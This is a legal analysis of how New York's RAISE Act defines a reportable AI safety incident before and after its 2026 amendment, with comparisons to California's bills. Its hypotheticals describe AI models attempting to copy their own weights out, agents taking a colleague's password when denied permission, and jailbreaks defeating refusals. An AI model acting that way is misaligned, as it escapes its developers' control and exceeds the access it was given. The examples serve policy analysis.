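# What Counts as a Safety Incident under New York's RAISE Act, Before and After Its Amendment

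## What the RAISE Act is and why it defines an incident

The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is a New York State law on the most powerful artificial intelligence models. From January 1, 2027, companies that build such models must publish information about them and report certain dangerous events to the state, normally within 72 hours. The law is meant to address very large-scale harm, such as a biological weapon built with a model's help or a cyberattack that a model carries out on its own. Reports go to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises New York's banks and insurers. By mid-November 2026, DIGIT had opened registration for the largest developers, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

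The Legislature passed the first version of the Act in June 2025 (the "June 2025 text"), and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. In March 2026 she signed a second bill, which repealed the June 2025 text entirely and replaced it with the "enacted text", drawn largely from a California law, SB 53. Each text lists events that a developer must report, and the two lists differ greatly.

### Which companies and which models

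The enacted text, set out in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026), sorts companies into two tiers. A frontier developer is any person or organisation outside government that has trained or started to train a frontier model. A large frontier developer is one whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up with a very large model and plenty of venture capital but little revenue is therefore in the lower tier.

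Large frontier developers, the upper tier, have most of the paperwork. They must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document describing how they test their models for catastrophic risk, protect them from theft and respond to incidents. They must also send DIGIT a summary, usually every three months, of any assessments they have made of catastrophic risk from using their own models in-house. Smaller developers must publish a short report with each new model and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Both tiers must report incidents, but only large frontier developers face civil penalties for failing to do so, as the law firm Davis Polk explains in its outline of the final Act.

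Many businesses that depend on AI fall outside the Act. A bank that runs its customer service on another company's model is not a frontier developer, and neither is a software firm that builds a product on such a model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists using, deploying, licensing and hosting among the activities that do not bring a company within the law. The Act also exempts academic research at New York's accredited colleges and universities. Coverage depends more on where the model is than on where the company is based, because the Act applies to any frontier model that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York.

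A "frontier" model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, which are single arithmetical steps such as multiplications. Ten thousand processors, each performing a thousand trillion operations a second, would take a little under four months to reach that figure. The count includes any later training by the developer as well as the original run. The model must also be general-purpose, meaning it can do a wide range of tasks, so a very large system built only to forecast the weather would not qualify.

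The June 2025 text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), used the same figure of 10^26 operations but also required the computation to cost more than $100 million. It also covered some smaller models made by "knowledge distillation", which means using a large model or its output to teach a smaller one to perform similarly. Such a model counted as a frontier model if the computing for it cost more than $5 million. The enacted text dropped both the cost requirement and the distillation clause. It therefore covers a model that passes 10^26 operations even if the computation cost $100 million or less, but seems to leave out a distilled model that comes close to the larger model's abilities with a fraction of the computation.

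A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. People who use a chatbot over the internet send text to the company's servers and get text back without ever receiving the weights, and the company can watch for misuse or close an account. Someone who copies the weights can run the model on other machines, where the developer can't monitor it, and can retrain it to remove its safeguards. The developer has no way to recall that copy. This is why both versions of the Act mention weights explicitly.

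### Reporting harm and reporting risk

The RAISE Act's definition of a safety incident determines which events a developer must report. When a developer suffers a break-in, or finds its model doing something it should not, it must report the event to the state by a deadline if the event meets that definition. The developer may report other events too, but the incident provisions do not require it to, however alarming its own engineers find them.

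The Act's other channels only partly make up for a narrow definition. Members of the public can file reports, but their form is for a "critical safety incident", the same defined term that applies to developers. Only large frontier developers submit the regular summaries about in-house use, and these cover risk assessments, so an isolated event may never appear in one. The definition also limits what everyone else can learn. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), individual reports are exempt from the state's public-records law. From 2028, DIGIT will give the governor and legislative leaders an annual account containing anonymised and aggregated information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. An event that no developer had to report may well be missing from that account.

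Drafters of such a law can require a report once somebody has been hurt, or once something has happened that makes serious harm more likely. American aviation rules do both. An aircraft operator must notify the National Transportation Safety Board of an accident, which broadly means that someone has died or been seriously injured, or that the aircraft has been substantially damaged. The operator must also report certain events even if they hurt nobody, including a fire in flight and a failure of the flight controls. Investigators can then look for the faulty part before it causes a death.

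The June 2025 text resembled the aviation model. It covered known mass harm as well as listed events, including theft of a model's weights, that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk" of such harm. The enacted text mostly requires death or injury, though it keeps one category that does not, for models that deceive their own developers. Suppose thieves copy the weights of a model that can give expert help with a biological weapon, and nobody has yet used the copy. Under the June 2025 text, the developer would have had a strong reason to report the theft within days. Under the enacted text, the theft becomes reportable in its own right only if it "results in death or bodily injury". When the Senate passed the bill, its Senate sponsor, Gounardes (2025), in *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, gave the theft of a dangerous model by a malicious actor as an example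 of what companies would have to disclose.

There are reasonable arguments for requiring a report only when harm has occurred. A company, a regulator and a court can usually agree that a death or injury happened, even if they dispute its cause. Deciding whether risk has increased takes judgement, and two companies with the same evidence may reach different conclusions. The more cautious one could send the state many minor reports while the other sends none. Reports of unexploited weaknesses are also sensitive, and a government office that collects them becomes a target for attackers.

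Small aviation accidents happen often enough to teach investigators something, but the AI harms at issue are meant to be rare and enormous. A reporting system limited to AI injuries might receive no reports for years and then receive one about a disaster, with no earlier record to compare it with. According to the Legislature's findings in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the bill that introduced the enacted text, reporting is meant to keep the authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". An injury can be the first sign of an emerging risk, but it is a late one, so the findings fit the definition that the bill removed better than the one it added.

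### How New York amends a law it has just made

The replacement came through a chapter amendment, a common procedure in New York. A governor who likes a bill's aim but not its contents can agree to sign it on condition that the Legislature passes a second bill changing it. Reinvent Albany's *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About "Chapter Amendments"*, a guide by a group that campaigns on state government, describes the bargain as a handshake among the governor, the Assembly and the Senate. They negotiate in private and the agreement is not legally binding, but the group knows of no chapter amendment that has been stopped or vetoed. The second bill has its own number and usually passes between January and March. The original bill is the law until the governor signs the second one.

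The name comes from the way the state numbers its statutes. Once the governor signs a bill, it receives a chapter number for that year, according to the New York City Bar Association's *New York State Legislative Process*. The original RAISE Act is chapter 699 of 2025, according to the *2025 end of session report*, and the amendment is chapter 96 of 2026.

Chapter amendments range from minor corrections to major rewrites. This one replaced every section of the article that the first bill had created, keeping the name. In December, the public had only a rough idea of how much would change. In her approval memo, which explained her signature, Governor Hochul objected that the bill imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She was criticizing the bill as a whole and did not single out its incident definition. She also promised that developers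 would report "critical safety incidents", which is the Californian term, but the passage that Berman and Oberfield (2025) reproduce in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* does not define it. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) gave a better warning, reporting that lawmakers would substantially rewrite the law the following year, largely to match California's language.

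The main dates below come from BillTrack50's *NY S06953* for the original bill, and from the law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) and BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* for the amendment.

- March 27, 2025: Senator Andrew Gounardes and colleagues introduce the bill, S6953.
- June 12, 2025: The Legislature passes its third version, S6953-B, together with the identical Assembly bill, A6453-B.
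- December 19, 2025: Hochul signs the June 2025 text, having agreed with legislative leaders to change it.
- January 6, 2026: Legislators introduce the chapter amendment, S8828 in the Senate.
- March 11, 2026: The Assembly passes S8828, completing its passage through both houses.
- March 27, 2026: Hochul signs S8828.
- January 1, 2027: The Act takes effect.

The governor could sign the RAISE Act six months after the legislature passed it because New York's time limit runs from the day a bill reaches the governor, and this one arrived only in December.

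The June 2025 text was to take effect 90 days after it became law, on March 19, 2026, but Hochul did not sign the bill postponing that date until March 27. On a literal reading, the old definition was therefore in force for eight days, though everyone involved knew it was about to be replaced. It has not bound anyone at any other time, and it will not unless the law changes again.

### Why so many summaries are out of date

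Governor Hochul and legislative leaders agreed on amendments to the RAISE Act in 2025, but the amendments, sometimes called the "2025 amendments", became law in 2026. In between, anyone explaining the Act had to choose between the text Hochul had signed and the expected amended version.

Early accounts of the RAISE Act differed in which version of the law they described. Alston & Bird, a law firm writing that winter, described the signed text, including the term "safety incident" and the effective date of March 19. The analysis in the National Law Review distinguished the statute "as literally enacted" from the promised changes and focused on the changes. Levi, Cruz Melendez and colleagues (2026), in *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law*, combined the two versions, giving the new revenue threshold as reported by others but keeping the old incident definition, with a footnote warning that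 the final amendments were not yet available. The sponsors' press release on the day of signing, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (New York State Senate, 2025), presented the agreed terms as the law's contents. It mentioned fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations, although the text Hochul signed that day allowed up to $30 million. Schwartz (2026), in *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, was more careful, noting on January 5 that the agreed revisions were not yet part of the enacted text.

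The confusion has continued past the winter because the amendment has a different bill number. A reader who looks up S6953, the number in most of the early news coverage, still finds the superseded wording. The quickest way to tell the versions apart is by their vocabulary. A summary that refers to a "safety incident" and to "critical harm" to 100 or more people describes the June 2025 text. The enacted text uses "critical safety incident" and "catastrophic risk", with a threshold of more than 50 people.

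## 2024 to June 2025: the first drafts and their Californian source

New York took its first definition of a safety incident almost word for word from SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the largest models write safety plans, pay for yearly outside audits and keep the ability to shut a model down. State Senator Scott Wiener sponsored the bill, and both houses passed it in August 2024. Google, Meta, OpenAI and prominent congressional Democrats such as Nancy Pelosi opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

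By early 2025 Alex Bores, a Democrat in the New York Assembly with a master's degree in computer science, had a draft bill that revived some of the failed California bill's ideas, according to *N.Y. State Bill Could Revive Dead California AI Bill*, an MIT Technology Review article republished by Government Technology. Open States' *A 6453* (2025) shows that Bores introduced the bill on March 5, 2025. Gounardes introduced it in the Senate about three weeks later. By then Wiener had announced a new and much narrower California bill, which became SB 53 and later supplied New York's second definition.

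### Four kinds of event

The final text of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), defined an "artificial intelligence safety incident" by a general test and a list of four kinds of event. The bill the New York State Legislature printed in March 2025 had the same list in the same order, but called the models it regulated "frontier models" instead of "covered models".

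| | SB 1047, final text | New York bill as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Test for every event | It "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" | It gives "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm" |
| Autonomous behavior | A model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" | Same words |
| Weight compromise | "Theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape of the model weights" | Same words |
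| Failure of controls | "Critical failure of technical or administrative controls", including limits on modifying the model | Same, with "any" before "technical" |
| Unauthorized use | Unauthorized use "to cause or materially enable critical harm" | Any unauthorized use |

New York also copied California's reporting deadline. Both bills required a developer to notify the state's attorney general within 72 hours of learning of an incident, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one had happened.

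The largest difference within the list is in unauthorized use. SB 1047's clause covered it only when someone used the model to bring about a critical harm, and New York's clause dropped that limit. If an intruder got into an unreleased model through an employee's account and had it write ordinary software, SB 1047's clause would not have applied. New York's would have, if the episode also met the general test. It might well have met that test if the model had no safeguards yet and the intruder could have asked it for help with a weapon. A drafter could have cut California's limiting phrase as repetition, since the general test already ties every event to critical harm, but the cut still made the clause wider.

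The general test changed too. Under SB 1047 the incident had to increase the risk, while in New York it had to be evidence that the risk was higher, whether or not the incident had raised it. Suppose engineers testing a new model see it try to copy its own weights to an outside server, and they block the attempt. A Californian developer could have argued that the attempt increased no risk, because nothing got out and the model was just as likely to try this the day before. A New York developer would have had a harder time, because the attempt is evidence of a danger that the company may not have known about.

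New York's rewording also removed an ambiguity. SB 1047 referred to the risk of a critical harm "occurring by means of" one of the four events, which could describe either how the risk increased or how the harm would come about. New York required an incident of a listed kind that met the test.

New York's coverage was less certain than California's only for customized models. SB 1047 applied to "derivatives" of a covered model as well as the model itself, and required developers to report incidents affecting any derivative they controlled. Derivatives included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and some copies that had been fine-tuned, or trained further on additional data. New York dropped the term, so a developer that lost a version customized for a single client would first have had to decide whether that version was still the "frontier model". But New York included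 distilled models, which SB 1047's derivatives did not, since they were all copies of some kind.

### A different critical harm

Every event on the list depends on the definition of critical harm, so changing that definition changes what a developer must report even when the list stays the same. New York's definition departed much further from the Californian source than its list did.

SB 1047's threshold was "mass casualties", which its definitions section did not quantify, or at least $500 million in damage. New York set its threshold at 100 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damages. Those figures were already in the draft that MIT Technology Review saw.

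New York's bill also reduced SB 1047's four routes to harm to two. Both bills covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and both covered a model that, with little human involvement, did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. SB 1047 had separate categories for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, even if the model had only given "precise instructions" for the attack, and for other grave harms of similar severity. New York's bill had neither category. An attack on a power grid could still have been a critical harm under that bill, but only if the model had acted with "limited human intervention". An attack that a hacker carried out by hand, following a model's instructions, would probably not have counted.

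New York's version was broader than SB 1047 in one respect. SB 1047 excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere. A developer could have relied on that exclusion if its model had gathered scattered public facts about a pathogen into usable instructions. New York had no such exclusion. It counted harm done by an "intervening human actor", meaning someone other than the developer, if the developer's activities had made the harm "substantially easier or more likely". Good instructions can do that even when every fact in them is public.

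In Pluribus News' *N.Y. lawmaker set to unveil AI safety bill*, Bores described the overall aim as "a simplified and streamlined bill that is nonetheless focused on the same problem". He had consulted the major AI companies, and spoke of removing the most controversial provisions, exempting universities and giving smaller companies more protection. The bill dropped the shutdown requirement and a planned state board that would have approved changes to the definitions. Government Technology quotes Bores as saying that some of the criticism of SB 1047 had been "in good faith" and had led to many changes. Bores does not mention the incident definition in these remarks. It probably survived because the fight over SB 1047 had mostly been about other things, such as the shutdown requirement, which critics attacked because a developer cannot shut down a model that others have already downloaded.

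### The A print: same definition, different recipient

When New York legislators amend a bill before passing it, they reprint the whole text and add a letter to its number. Each version is called a print. The Assembly's A print came out on May 16, 2025 and the Senate's on June 3, according to Open States' *S 6953* (2025) and its companion page for the Assembly bill. The B print followed in both houses on June 9, three days before the final votes.

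The A print of the Senate bill did not change the definitions of safety incident and critical harm. Reports would now go to the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services, which had to share them with the attorney general on request. The clause requiring this called them "critical safety incident" disclosures, using a phrase that would later appear in the enacted text, although the bill defined only a "safety incident". The B print dropped that clause, and reports would go to both offices.

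The A print also changed the maximum fines for violations, including failure to report. The introduced bill had set them at 5 percent of the computing cost of the developer's frontier models, and 15 percent for repeat violations. The A print changed these to $10 million and $30 million. It also required developers to describe how they tested whether a model could "evade the control" of its developer or user. A company that had run such tests could have compared a real escape attempt with the results.

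Opposition continued. In late May, with about two weeks left in the session, Pluribus News' *N.Y. lawmakers make final push for AI regulations* reported on a letter from industry groups and technology advocates saying the bill would "impose unworkable burdens on technology developers". Bores answered that the major companies had already made voluntary promises under the Biden administration to do much of what the bill required. By then he was also describing the bill as narrowed and simplified, but the cuts that most affected the incident definition came later.

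### The B print: one addition and several cuts

The B print became the June 2025 text. In the New York State Senate copy, its definition of a safety incident begins with a new category, "a known incidence of critical harm", followed by the old list and test.

The addition closed a gap, because the earlier prints covered only four kinds of event and a catastrophe was not one of them. Suppose a paying customer had used a model through an ordinary account to help build a weapon that killed 200 people. The model had done what the user asked, and nobody had touched the weights. The developer would have had to decide whether the customer's use was "unauthorized" because it broke the terms of service, or whether the model's failure to refuse was a "critical failure" of controls. A lawyer could have argued either point both ways. Under the new category, the deaths would have counted as a safety incident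 if they met the definition of critical harm.

That definition became narrower in the same print. SB 1047 had covered crimes by a model acting with "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and New York's first two prints had shortened this to "limited human intervention". The B print required "no meaningful human intervention". The change matters most when people and software share the work. Suppose a criminal group picks the targets for a cyberattack and approves a few key steps while a model does everything else. In March, a billion-dollar loss from that attack would have been a critical harm because the human intervention was limited. In June, the developer could have argued that choosing the targets was clearly a meaningful intervention. Evidence that its model was good at this kind of attack would then not have been evidence of a risk of critical harm, and the developer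 might not have reported an incident that revealed this ability.

The rule on harm done through another person changed even more. In place of the single condition that the developer had made the harm substantially easier or more likely, the B print set three, and all of them had to be met:

- The developer's activities were a "substantial factor" in bringing about the harm.
- The other person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of those activities.
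- Different design, security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

These ideas come from American law on negligence and defective products, where courts use them to decide who pays after an injury. They fit awkwardly into a duty to report within 72 hours, often before anyone has been hurt. If a foreign intelligence service steals a model's weights, the developer has to judge whether an attack that has not happened, by people it may not be able to identify, would be a probable consequence of how it stored the weights.

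Under the preventability condition, a company with excellent security could argue that no reasonable measure would have stopped the thieves, so any harm they did would not legally be critical harm and the theft was not evidence of a risk of it. On that reading, better defenses weakened a developer's duty to report when those defenses failed. A developer that did report would come close to admitting that it could have prevented the harm, because it had to state why the incident qualified. The B print softened this a little by preserving a developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible. The sponsors surely did not mean to let well-defended companies keep quiet about thefts, since Gounardes used the theft of a dangerous model as an example of what the bill would bring to light. But the wording gave a reluctant company an argument for not reporting one.

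Three smaller edits also narrowed the bill's coverage. The earlier prints had counted harm from a developer's "creation, use, storage, or release" of a model, and the B print deleted "creation". A developer could then have argued that the bill did not cover damage done by a model still in training and not yet in use. The first two prints had also counted every distilled version of a frontier model, however cheap. The B print excluded those that cost $5 million or less in computing, so the theft of a small but capable one was no longer reportable. Finally, the B print counted only the computing for a model's "final training run" toward its cost, so some models that had cost more than $100 million with earlier runs included might have fallen below the threshold.

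The B print also removed other ways for the state to find out about a problem. The introduced bill and the A print had required an annual independent audit and had protected employees who told the attorney general about an unreasonable or substantial risk of critical harm, even if their employer was not breaking any law. Both provisions were gone by June 9. This left the state more dependent on developers' own incident reports at the same time as the definition of a safety incident was being narrowed.

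The sponsors explained the cuts only in general terms. On the day the bill passed, Gounardes called it "targeted" and focused on "the most urgent, severe risks". On June 24, Bores went on the radio to discuss how the measure "was curtailed during the amendment process", according to Capitol Pressroom's *Legislature wants safeguards on cutting-edge AI research* (2025). The industry's complaint about unworkable burdens is the most likely reason the definition of critical harm was narrowed. Companies worried about being blamed for what their customers do had much to gain from the new three-part rule. Its drafters seem to have been thinking about liability rather than about which events the state would want reported.

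## June 2025: the definition the Legislature passed

The June 2025 text defines a safety incident in one long sentence, subdivision 13 of section 1420. An event can qualify in either of two ways. It can be a "known incidence of critical harm", which means that the disaster has already happened. Otherwise it must be one of four listed events, and must happen in a way that "provides demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". As a formula:

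safety incident = known critical harm OR (listed event AND evidence of increased risk)

The evidence-of-risk test applies to every listed event, but accounts of the bill often left out either the test or the list. WXXI News' *NY lawmakers want to avoid 'critical harm' by AI* (2025) gave "a model acting on its own without a user prompting it" as an example of what developers would have to report. It omitted the test, without which developers would have had to report every unprompted action by a chatbot. Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* included the test but omitted the list, so it described anything that could increase the risk of critical harm as an incident. It also gave the threshold for critical harm as 100 million people instead of 100. *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), a summary by the law firm Hunton, includes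 both the test and the list.

The list excludes some alarming discoveries. If a developer's staff test a new model and find that it can guide a novice through making a nerve agent, they have very strong evidence of risk. But the testers asked for the answer and had permission to use the model, the weights stayed where they were, and the model had no safeguards yet that could fail. None of the four listed events took place, so the finding is not a safety incident. The June 2025 text addressed such findings with two other rules. It barred a developer from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it required the developer to keep its test results. Neither rule required the developer to report the finding to the state.

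### Critical harm

Critical harm appears in both halves of the formula. Its first requirement is at least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damages to "rights in money or property". Deaths and serious injuries count together, so 30 deaths and 70 serious injuries are enough. The bill doesn't define "serious injury", although the drafters could have borrowed the definition of "serious physical injury" in New York's penal law. It also doesn't require all the harm to come from a single event. If a model defrauded thousands of people over a year, the attorney general could have argued for adding up their losses.

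During the Assembly debate, Jacob Blumencranz asked Alex Bores, the bill's Assembly sponsor, about a model that brought down a plane with 87 passengers, which would fall below the cut-off of 100 for critical harm. Bores answered that existing liability law already dealt with harm after the fact, and that the number was meant to show developers which extreme cases they had to plan for. The cut-off excludes fewer incidents from reporting than it seems to. Crashing an airliner unprompted would be behavior that no user requested, which is a listed event, and 87 deaths are good evidence that the next crash could kill 150, so the developer would have had to report the crash anyway.

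A large developer's "use, storage, or release" of a frontier model must also have caused or "materially enabled" the harm. "Storage" is meant to cover thefts, and "use" includes a company's use of its own model. Bores emphasized internal use in The Cognitive Revolution's *The RAISE Act*, a podcast interview recorded about a month before the bill passed, saying that more of the risk was now coming from models that companies run internally. Bores relied on the definition of "deploy", which includes in-house use but exempts training and evaluation. The reporting duty does not use the word "deploy" and applies to each safety incident "affecting the frontier model", so an event during an evaluation could also qualify.

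Finally, the harm must come about in one of two ways. The first is the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, which excludes ordinary explosives. If a model helped someone build a truck bomb that killed 200 people, the deaths would not have been critical harm, because the bomb was not one of these weapons and a person carried out the attack.

The other way is through the model's own conduct. The model must act with "no meaningful human intervention" and do something that would be a crime under New York's penal law if a human did it. The crime must require intent, recklessness or gross negligence. Soliciting or aiding such a crime also counts, so hiring someone to commit arson could qualify.

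When the podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, remarked that about 100 people die on American roads every day, Bores replied that the bill was not about accidents but about "automated crime" or weapons of mass destruction. That is nearly right, but a sufficiently reckless accident would have counted. If a model running a chemical plant overrode repeated alarms to keep production going and the resulting leak killed 120 people, the leak could have qualified, because a human operator who did the same might be guilty of criminally negligent homicide.

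Comparing the model with a human partly avoids the need to prove that software has a guilty mind. But moving money into the wrong account is a crime if a human does it on purpose and not if they do it by mistake, so somebody still has to decide which human to compare the model with. The wording also fits only loosely with New York's penal law, which recognizes four guilty states of mind: intent, knowledge, recklessness and criminal negligence. The bill left out knowledge and used "gross negligence", which is not one of the four. A court would probably have treated gross negligence as criminal negligence, but it was unclear whether the bill covered crimes that depend on knowledge alone.

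Bores also told Labenz that the bill did not require developers to take account of cyber risk, because it was perhaps too late for that. The bill left out SB 1047's cyberattack category, but it still covered some cyberattacks. Computer tampering is a crime that requires intent in New York, so a model that broke into a bank's systems on its own and destroyed $1 billion of property would have met the definition.

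### Harm done by other people

Where an "intervening human actor" inflicts the harm, the B print's three conditions apply: substantial factor, probable consequence and preventability.

Suppose a company's tests show that its model answers detailed questions about pathogens, and the company releases it without a filter. A small group with no training then uses the model to make a weapon that leaves 150 people seriously ill. All three conditions are met. Now suppose the attacker is a chemist with thirty years' experience who used the model only to translate a published paper. The injuries are the same, but they do not count as critical harm because the model was hardly a substantial factor.

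Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, published by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, could mislead readers about this definition. Its table reverses the last condition, so that the harm must be one that nobody could reasonably have prevented. The table also includes the phrase "limited human intervention", which the Legislature had replaced before the vote.

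These conditions matter most for weapons, since a model's own crimes already require that no human intervened meaningfully. The two rules still overlap when a person starts a model on a task and leaves it to run. For example, a thief might tell a model to empty as many bank accounts as it can, then leave it unattended. If that instruction is a meaningful intervention, the definition covers a model's crimes only when no one suggested them. If it is not, the developer could still have argued that the thief inflicted the harm and that the theft was not a probable consequence of releasing the model.

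### When a disaster is "known"

The text counts only a "known" incidence of critical harm. "Incidence" normally means a rate, but the drafters evidently meant an instance. The text leaves open who must know, and what they must know. Suppose an outbreak kills 150 people, and investigators find only months later that the culprits had relied on a model. Critical harm includes the model's part in the deaths, so the sensible reading is that the harm became known when the developer learned of that part, even though everybody knew about the deaths at once.

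It was less clear how sure a developer had to be. The reporting duty began once a developer had facts that supported a "reasonable belief" that a safety incident had occurred, which suggests that a well-founded suspicion was enough. But a reluctant developer could have argued that a suspected disaster was not a known one and waited for the police to finish investigating. The purpose of the duty favors the first reading, because a report that arrived after the trial would do little to help the state respond to a mass poisoning. Even so, developers did not have to look for such a connection.

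### The four listed events

For each kind of event, it is easy to find a case that plainly qualifies and one that plainly does not.

| Listed event | Clearly a safety incident | Clearly not a safety incident |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous behavior | Asked to tidy a laboratory's files, a model orders the DNA of a dangerous virus from a supplier | Asked to fix a bug, a model also renames some variables in the program |
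| Weight compromise | From a badly secured server, a terrorist group copies the weights of a model that gives expert help with nerve agents | A developer deliberately publishes a model's weights |
| Failure of controls | An update turns off the filter on questions about pathogens, and for two days users get detailed instructions | The filter that stops a chatbot from swearing breaks for an afternoon |
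| Unauthorized use | With a stolen staff password, an extremist gets an unreleased model to plan a radiological attack | An employee's teenager borrows a work account to do homework |

The renamed variables, the swearing and the homework do not count as safety incidents because they are not evidence of anything worse. The deliberate publication is not a listed event, since the text covers only "inadvertent" release. The harder cases depend on the wording of each clause.

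#### Autonomous behavior

The first clause covers a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". This is hard to apply to AI agents, which are models that choose their own steps in a task and use tools such as a web browser. Labenz told Bores about a friend whose coding assistant worked around an obstacle and changed a database in ways the friend had not intended. He suspected that events like this were triggering the clause "a lot". Bores conceded that such events might satisfy the clause by itself, and relied on the evidence-of-risk test to exclude them.

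Bores's broader reading makes more sense than the narrower one a developer could have defended, in which every step toward a requested goal is "at the request of a user". Under the narrower reading, a model told to make money could rob a bank without doing anything unrequested, and the clause would miss the behavior that worries people most. The drawback of Bores's reading is that which incidents count depends almost entirely on the test.

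An agent that lacks permission to finish a software job might search the company's files for a colleague's password and use it. Nobody asked for that step, so on the broader reading it is a listed event. It is doubtful, though, whether it is evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. One company might see a minor breach of office rules in an attempt to finish the job, while another might see a model that breaks into accounts when denied permission, and worry about what it would do with access to a payment system.

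The word "user" is also hard to apply during much of a model's training, when automated programs set the tasks and there may be no user in the ordinary sense. On a literal reading, almost everything the model does at that stage is behavior that no user requested.

#### Weight compromise

The second clause lists "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape" of a model's weights. "Malicious use" is the only item that isn't a way of losing control of a file, and it matters most for developers that publish their weights. Publication is not an incident, but it is malicious use if someone later strips the safeguards from a downloaded copy and sets out to make a weapon with it. Bores described the bill as neutral between open and closed models. In practice, a company that published its weights could have had to report incidents for years afterward,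 but only those it heard about.

A theft of encrypted weights is harder to classify. The thief can't use the weights without the key, so the developer could have said that the risk had not changed. But the theft shows that someone wants the model and can get past the company's defenses. It would be weak evidence of increased risk if the key were kept in a different building under separate protection, but strong evidence if the same intruder had been reading the key-holder's email.

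The clause also does not cover distillation, in which a rival trains a new model on the original model's answers to millions of questions, without access to its weights. If distillation counted as an incident at all, the developer would have to treat it as unauthorized use.

#### Critical failure of controls

Controls may be technical, like a filter, or administrative, like a rule that a safety committee must approve each release. The clause specifically includes controls on modifying a model. A service that lets customers retrain a model on their own data might have such a control, and the control would fail if a customer could use a small file of examples to remove the model's refusals. The text does not define "critical", which could describe how important the control was or how completely it broke down.

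As an example of an administrative failure, Labenz said that Microsoft had launched an early version of its Bing chatbot in India and a few other countries without the approval of a safety board it had set up with OpenAI. Labenz doubted that the model was powerful enough to matter, but asked whether the same lapse with a stronger one would qualify. Bores said that it might, but that a company probably has not introduced a real risk if it switches on a feature by mistake, monitors the platform the whole time and switches the feature off again. Bores added that this depends on the feature and on how well the company can see what people did with it.

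That answer makes monitoring part of the definition in practice. If two companies made the same mistake with the same feature, the one with complete records could show that nobody had misused it. The other would not know whether anyone had, so it could offer less reassurance but would also have less evidence that anything had gone wrong.

#### Unauthorized use

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. Most companies forbid jailbreaking in their terms of service, so it is arguably unauthorized use. But the user usually has a valid account and permission to use the model, and misusing a service is different from using it without permission.

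The U.S. Supreme Court considered a similar question about computers in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant had looked up a license plate in a police database in return for money. The Court held that he had not exceeded "authorized access" under the federal computer-crime law because his job gave him access to the database, even though department policy forbade the search. New York's bill uses a different phrase, but a developer's lawyers would surely have cited the case. The bill's wording also helps them a little, because its description of a safety protocol mentions "unauthorized access to, or misuse of" frontier models, as if the two were different.

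The answer hardly matters for serious jailbreaks, because the developer could have reported them as a critical failure of technical controls instead. If a prompt gets past a model's refusals on biological weapons, the training and filters that should have stopped it have failed.

### The evidence-of-risk test

Because the clauses are so broad, what counts as an incident depends mostly on the test. Bores explained it to Labenz with two examples. If an employee forgets to log out and the janitor sees some code on the screen, "that's not a thing", but if China steals the code, it is. (The clause protects weights, so the theft of code alone would have had to qualify as a failure of controls.) In both cases someone has seen something secret without permission, but the cases differ in what that person can do with it.

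The same holds for jailbreaks. Users constantly jailbreak popular chatbots, and most of these jailbreaks produce rude poems or imitations of celebrities. A developer would not have had to report these, even if there were thousands. But if a single user obtained correct and complete instructions for making a virus more contagious, that conversation could have been an incident, even if the user was a researcher who deleted the answer and told the company about the flaw.

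Bores said the bill relied "largely" on the company's own judgment to make this distinction. A developer applying the test would have had to decide what made evidence "demonstrable" and what baseline to use in judging whether the risk had "increased."

"Demonstrable" means the developer could show the evidence to somebody else. A log of the model's actions or a test that others can repeat would have been enough, but an engineer's unease about the model would not. Gluck reads the phrase as setting a stricter threshold for reporting, while noting that the bill still required action without any confirmed harm. A developer did not have to prove that a stolen model would be used in an attack, only to have concrete evidence that an attack had become more likely. The word's weakness is that it favors companies that keep poor records, since they have less to demonstrate.

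"Increased" implies a baseline, but the text does not specify one. One possible baseline is the risk just before the event. This works well for a theft, which creates a dangerous copy that did not exist the day before, but badly for a discovery. Suppose a model has been on sale for 200 days when someone finds a phrase that turns off all its safeguards. The phrase would have worked on the first day, so in one sense the model is no more dangerous than before.

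The other possibility is to compare the risk with what the developer had believed it to be. The phrase would then be an incident because the company thought its safeguards worked and now knows they don't. This reading fits the text better, since New York had dropped SB 1047's requirement that the event itself increase the risk. It also fits thezvi's view in *RTFB*, a clause-by-clause commentary supporting the bill, that the test is met when something in the safety protocols goes wrong and the developer becomes more worried as a result.

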